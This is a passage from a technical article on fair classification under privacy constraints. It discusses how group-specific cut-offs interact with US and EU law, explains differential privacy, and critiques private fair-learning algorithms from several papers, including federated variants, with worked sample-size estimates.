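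Suppose 80% of the men and 20% of the women work in construction, and that occupation adds no information about whether they will repay. To reduce the approval gap to 0.10, the bank needs a cut-off of 0.60 for construction workers and 0.40 for others. The error is then 30.0%, compared with 29.2% for the rule that uses sex, so the limit raises the error by almost three times as much when the bank uses occupation instead of sex.

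The burden also falls on different people. A woman in construction with a probability of 0.55 would get a loan if there were no limit. The limit is meant to help women, but with it she is denied the loan, while a man in an office job with a probability of 0.45 gets one.

Using the same cut-off for everyone avoids this but does not remove the gaps. At 0.5, the PPV is 0.75 for men and 0.65 for women, even though the probabilities are exactly right for both. *From Soft Classifiers to Hard Decisions* (2018) proves that for some calibrated scores no shared cut-off equalises PPV, apart from trivial and special cases.

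### What the law allows

US law is strictest about the simplest method, which is to use a different cut-off for each group. Since 1991, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act has forbidden employers to use different cut-off scores on employment-related tests by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act bars lenders from discriminating by race or sex in any part of a credit transaction, except in certain special lending programmes, so the bank could not use cut-offs of 0.56 for men and 0.44 for women. In 2023 the Supreme Court ruled against race-conscious admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina.

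Title VII also makes an employer liable for disparate impact, where a neutral rule excludes one group much more often and the employer can't show that the job requires it. Federal hiring guidelines treat a selection rate below four fifths of the highest group's rate as a warning sign. The bank's original rates of 37.5% and 62.5% would fall below that threshold, with a ratio of 0.60, while the rates of 45% and 55% would clear it, with a ratio of 0.82. An April 2025 executive order told federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact rules, but it didn't change the statute, and individuals can still sue under it.

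An American employer can therefore be liable for a gap that it is not allowed to close with group-specific cut-offs. It can still compare the effects of rules that ignore race and sex, as the bank does in Alabi and colleagues' loan example. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled that after giving a promotion test, a city could not discard it because of its results by race without strong evidence that using the results would make the city liable. The Court left employers free to consider how to design a test fairly before giving it. It is less clear whether a rule that estimates race from other features counts as using race.

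Under the EU's Racial Equality Directive of 2000, giving someone a worse outcome because of their ethnic origin is direct discrimination, which a business generally can't justify by its aims. A higher cut-off for one ethnic group would be direct discrimination unless it qualified as positive action, and the Court of Justice has rejected hiring rules that give women automatic priority. In 2011 the same court barred insurers from using sex to set individual premiums. A neutral rule with unequal effects is lawful if it is an appropriate and necessary means to a legitimate aim.

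European law also restricts the data. The General Data Protection Regulation generally prohibits processing data on ethnic origin, religion, health or sexual orientation, with listed exceptions. The prohibition doesn't cover sex or age. The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, lets providers of high-risk systems process the prohibited kinds of data where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Providers must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. They must also keep the sensitive data from other parties and delete it once they have corrected the bias. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending this permission to other AI systems. The permission doesn't override the ban on direct discrimination when the system makes its decisions.

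## What does it cost to keep people's group membership private?

Enforcing a limit on group losses requires data on people's groups, which the law may forbid a company to collect.

One proposal is to have a third party hold the data on group membership. For example, a lender keeps its files, a regulator keeps the applicants' race, and the two train a classifier jointly, using cryptography that hides each side's data from the other. Jagielski, Kearns and colleagues (2018), in *Differentially Private Fair Learning*, object that the finished classifier can still reveal group membership. A support vector machine, for example, stores some of its training cases, so if race is one of the features, anyone who can inspect the model can read the race of those people.

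Exact statistics also leak private information. Suppose the regulator reports that the bank approved 120 of 200 women and, after Ana applies, 121 of 201. Anyone who sees both reports learns Ana's sex and that the bank approved her.

### What differential privacy promises

Differential privacy limits how much one person's data can affect what a method publishes. Take two datasets, D and D′, that differ in one person's record. A randomised method M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every set S of possible results,

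P(M(D) in S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) in S) + δ

In this section ε measures privacy, not a permitted error. With ε = 0.1, one person's record can make a result at most 1.11 times as likely. With ε = 1 the factor is 2.7, and with ε = 5 it is 148. δ allows a small probability that this limit fails. Publishing one randomly chosen record out of n satisfies the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 1/n, so δ must be far smaller than 1/n. Privacy is called pure if δ = 0 and approximate otherwise.

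Methods usually keep group membership private by adding noise to group counts. If one person changes group, one count falls by 1 and another rises by 1. Adding noise with an average size of 2/ε people to each count hides the change. With ε = 1, the average size is 2 people, which hardly matters for a group of 500 but badly distorts the count for a group of ten.

Jagielski et al. and Alabi mainly use a weaker version, which needs less noise because D and D′ differ only in one person's recorded group. *Stochastic Differentially Private and Fair Learning* (2022) defends this version for companies that need the sensitive attribute to train a fair model but can't use it openly. But if postcodes predict race perfectly, a private method may reveal that pattern, and a company that knows the postcodes can then work out everyone's race. *Private Rate-Constrained Optimization with Applications to Fair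 Learning* (Yaghini, Menart et al., 2025) adds that people can still be identified from their other data.

A private method must also tolerate some difference in approval rates between groups, unless it gives everyone the same chance of approval. Under pure privacy, any classifier that the method might return for one dataset is also possible for every other dataset of that size. If the method always equalised approval rates exactly, each classifier it might return would have to do so however people were assigned to groups, and only a classifier that gives everyone the same chance of approval can do that.

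### Drawing a classifier with weighted chances

The simpler of Alabi's two algorithms uses the penalty lemma's h, which is the objective plus a charge G for breaking the limit. It draws a classifier with probability proportional to

exp(−ε h / (2Δ))

where Δ is the most that one record can change h. Changing one record multiplies this expression by at most e^(ε/2) in either direction. The sum over all classifiers, which turns the expressions into probabilities, also changes by at most that factor. Each probability therefore changes by a factor of at most e^ε, which is pure privacy.

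In the invented example, a limit of 0.35 on B's loss becomes 0.07 when we divide errors by the size of the whole dataset, as Alabi does. With G = 10, h is 0.26 for c1, 0.18 for c2 and 0.50 for c3, and Δ is 11/n. If these three are the only candidates and ε = 1, the chances are:

| Cases | c1 | c2 | c3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 36% | 52% | 12% |
| 1,000 | 3% | 97% | almost 0% |

With N candidates, the drawn classifier's h is usually within about 2Δ ln N / ε of the lowest. An infinite family can label n cases in only about n^V ways, where V is its VC dimension, so ln N is about V ln n. The lemma sets G at about √K/α, which makes Δ about K/(αn). Requiring an error of at most α then gives a sample size, up to logarithms, of

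n ≈ K V / (ε α²)

Checking every labelling is infeasible for rich families of classifiers, since 1,000 cases and V = 10 allow up to about 10³⁰ labellings. Alabi's algorithm runs in polynomial time if the losses are convex in the classifier's parameters, the allowed parameters form a convex set, and f and g never fall when a group's loss rises. The number of parameters then replaces V. Ceilings on a convex loss meet these conditions. Error rates don't because they aren't convex, and parity limits don't because raising one group's loss can narrow the gap between groups.

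### Making every training run private

Alabi's other algorithm keeps the penalty method's rounds but replaces each weighted-loss minimiser with a private one. The private minimiser draws a classifier at random, and is less likely to draw one with a higher weighted loss. The algorithm then returns a random draw from all the rounds.

Each round uses up some privacy. Over T rounds the total grows roughly with √T, so each round can use only about ε/√T. The minimiser must also be accurate to about α²/K^1.5, because the large charge G magnifies its errors. Alabi gives T as about K⁴/α², which leads to

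n ≈ K⁴ V / (ε α³)

The number of rounds is polynomial, but each round is fast only if the private minimiser is fast. Alabi guarantees a fast minimiser for convex losses with non-negative weights, and gives least-squares regression as an example.

The proof has two problems. First, it requires T to be at least about K³(1 + G)²/α², which is K⁴/α⁴ when G is √K/α, but the next line drops the division by α². With the larger T, the sample size is K⁴V/(εα⁴). Second, the proof counts only the privacy loss from the minimiser, although the algorithm also computes the group weights from exact group losses. A single record can determine whether a limit counts as broken, and so whether the penalty applies. The natural repair would be to add noise to the measured violations, as Jagielski and colleagues do.

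### The gap between the algorithms and the lower bounds

Alabi also proves how much data any private method needs in the worst case. In the problem used in the proof, each case is an arrow of length 1 in K dimensions, and the best decision is the direction of the average arrow. If a private method could find this direction accurately from too few cases, it could also estimate the average more accurately than earlier theorems show is possible.

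The table uses K = 4, V = 10, ε = 1 and α = 0.05, and leaves out constants and logarithms.

| Result | Formula | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted draw | KV / (εα²) | 16,000 |
| Private rounds, as stated | K⁴V / (εα³) | 20 million |
| Private rounds, with T = K⁴/α⁴ | K⁴V / (εα⁴) | 410 million |
| Lower bound, pure privacy | K / (εα) | 80 |
| Lower bound, approximate privacy | √K / (εα) | 40 |

For the weighted draw, the gap is a factor of V/α. The V comes from searching a rich family, whereas the decision in the lower-bound problem has only K dimensions. The 1/α comes from the charge G, which multiplies the influence of each record. If the decision-maker knew in advance that G = 2 was enough, the formula would give √K V(1 + G)/(εα), or 1,200 cases. In the invented example a charge of 1.2 was enough, but finding this out from the data would use up privacy. The private rounds need still more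 data because they divide the privacy among many training runs, each of which must be very accurate.

Alabi calls the results optimal among methods that merge the objective and the limit into one function, but the two lower-bound theorems don't show this. Without privacy, the best methods for learning across groups need about (K + V)/α² cases, or 5,600 here. At ε = 1, the weighted draw needs only about three times as many.

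### Private equalised odds

Jagielski and colleagues give two methods for equalised odds. One is a private version of Hardt and colleagues' post-processing method. It counts the cases for each combination of group, true label and classifier's prediction, adds noise to the counts, and solves the usual linear program with slightly looser limits.

With 10,000 cases, two groups and ε = 1, there is a 95% probability that the error is at most 0.024 higher than with ordinary post-processing. The gap in error rates exceeds the limit by at most 0.016 if each combination of group and label holds a quarter of the cases. If the smallest combination holds 5%, this bound rises to 0.085, so the guarantee is again weakest for small groups.

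The other method adds noise to both players' moves in the game between learner and regulator. A higher cap on the multipliers requires more rounds, and privacy then requires more noise in each round. A high cap therefore reduces accuracy, while a low cap allows larger breaches of the limit.

This conflict disappears if the limit covers only false positive rates and the classifier may use people's group. Jagielski and colleagues also prove that if the classifier may not use group, the lowest achievable error can be much more sensitive to one person's group. In their example, one person's effect on that error is on the order of 1/(γm) instead of 1/m, where γ is the permitted gap and m is the number of cases. For γ = 0.01 and 10,000 cases, that is 0.01 instead of 0.0001.

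### Is Alabi's method exponentially better?

In the abstract, Alabi claims an exponential improvement over this private game in some cases, but the theorems give only a polynomial one. For A groups, the bound is A⁴V/(εα³) cases for the improved method and A³V/(εα^(3+r)) for the game, where r is larger when the smallest combination of group and label is smaller. The game's bound is 1/(A α^r) times the other, which is 10 times for two groups, α = 0.05 and a smallest share q of 5% (r = 1).

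Even that advantage depends on how the comparison treats each method. For the game, Alabi sets the cap on the multipliers equal to the number of groups, a choice that Jagielski and colleagues justify only for the special case of false positive rates. Equalised odds needs a cap of about 1/α. The bound for Alabi's own method applies to losses divided by n, but equalised odds uses rates within groups, and one record can change those rates by 1/(qn) instead of 1/n. Alabi's rule for steep functions then replaces α with αq.

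| Cases needed per unit of V, with ε = 1 | As Alabi compares them | With both changes |
|---|---|---|
| Private game | 1.3 million | 130 million |
| Alabi's private rounds | 130,000 | 1 billion |

The advantage reverses, even with Alabi's lower number of rounds. These are upper bounds that omit constants, so they don't show which method works better in practice.

Alabi's result also applies to a smoothed limit, which replaces the largest gap with a weighted average that gives the largest gap the most weight. With gaps of 0.06 and 0 and mild smoothing, the average is 0.039, so a classifier could pass a limit of 0.05 even though its largest gap exceeds it. Alabi acknowledges that the comparison isn't direct, because the two methods also assume different private training routines.

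### Experiments with private limits

Jagielski and colleagues tested both of their methods on the Communities and Crime dataset, which has about 2,000 records. Private post-processing gave good combinations of error and fairness at useful levels of ε, but the private game did so only at values of ε too large to give meaningful privacy. They calculate that with ten times as much data, the game would give the same results at a useful level of ε. The hardest case is therefore a small organisation that can't legally use people's group membership in its decisions, and so can't use post-processing.

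Yaghini and colleagues protect each person's whole record, not only their group membership. Their method, RaCO-DP, trains on small batches and counts how many members of each group the model assigns to each class. It adds noise to these counts, then uses them to check every limit. One person adds a total of 1 to the counts however many limits there are, so more limits on the same groups need no extra noise. The method also caps each example's influence on a training step and adds noise to the step.

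On standard tables of personal data, RaCO-DP was more accurate than earlier private methods at any given gap between groups, and sometimes nearly matched training without privacy. It also handled parity limits on 18 groups at once. On CelebA, it reached 90% accuracy with a gap of 0.10 in approval rates at ε = 1, using an image network of 6.4 million parameters, compared with 95% accuracy without privacy.

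Yaghini and colleagues conclude that the conflict between privacy and fairness may be smaller than researchers believed. They attribute their favourable results to small models, large samples, and short training, often only a few dozen steps. Even without noise, capping each example's influence can keep the method from meeting a limit. This happened on the Adult dataset when they required a false negative rate of zero and set the cap too low.

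### Data that stays in separate places

Federated learning trains one model on data held by several organisations, such as hospitals, without collecting the records in one place. *Fair Federated Learning via Bounded Group Loss* (Hu, Wu and Smith, 2022) adds a ceiling on each group's loss over all the sites together. In each round, every site trains the current model on its own records and sends the model changes and its group losses to a central server. The server averages the changes and, after several rounds, raises the multipliers of groups whose loss is above the ceiling. A stricter version sets a ceiling for each combination of group and true label.

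The method was tested on COMPAS, CelebA and employment data divided by US state. Its largest group loss and its error were both lower than with ordinary federated training. It also did better than imposing the ceilings separately at each site, because the mix of people differs between sites.

This arrangement keeps the raw records at each site, but it is not differentially private. The server receives exact group losses, so if a hospital has only one patient from some group, its report reveals the model's loss on that patient. The finished model can also leak training data, as a support vector machine can. Hu, Wu and Smith leave these risks to future work.

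In *Federated fairness-aware classification under differential privacy*, Xue and Yu (2026) make each site's messages private. Their method sets a separate cut-off for each group. Each site sends noisy estimates of how likely people with given features are to have a positive label, then noisy counts for choosing cut-offs that meet a parity limit.

Suppose there are 1,024 possible cut-offs. Adding up noisy counts for the intervals above one of them could combine more than 1,000 errors. To reduce this noise, Xue and Yu also count people in intervals two, four, eight and more times as wide. Any total then needs at most about ten noisy counts, and each person is counted only about ten times.

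The extra error can be divided into four parts by source: the difficulty of the classification problem, learning it privately, imposing the parity limit, and enforcing that limit privately. A decision-maker can therefore see whether a loss of accuracy comes mainly from too little data, from privacy or from the limit.
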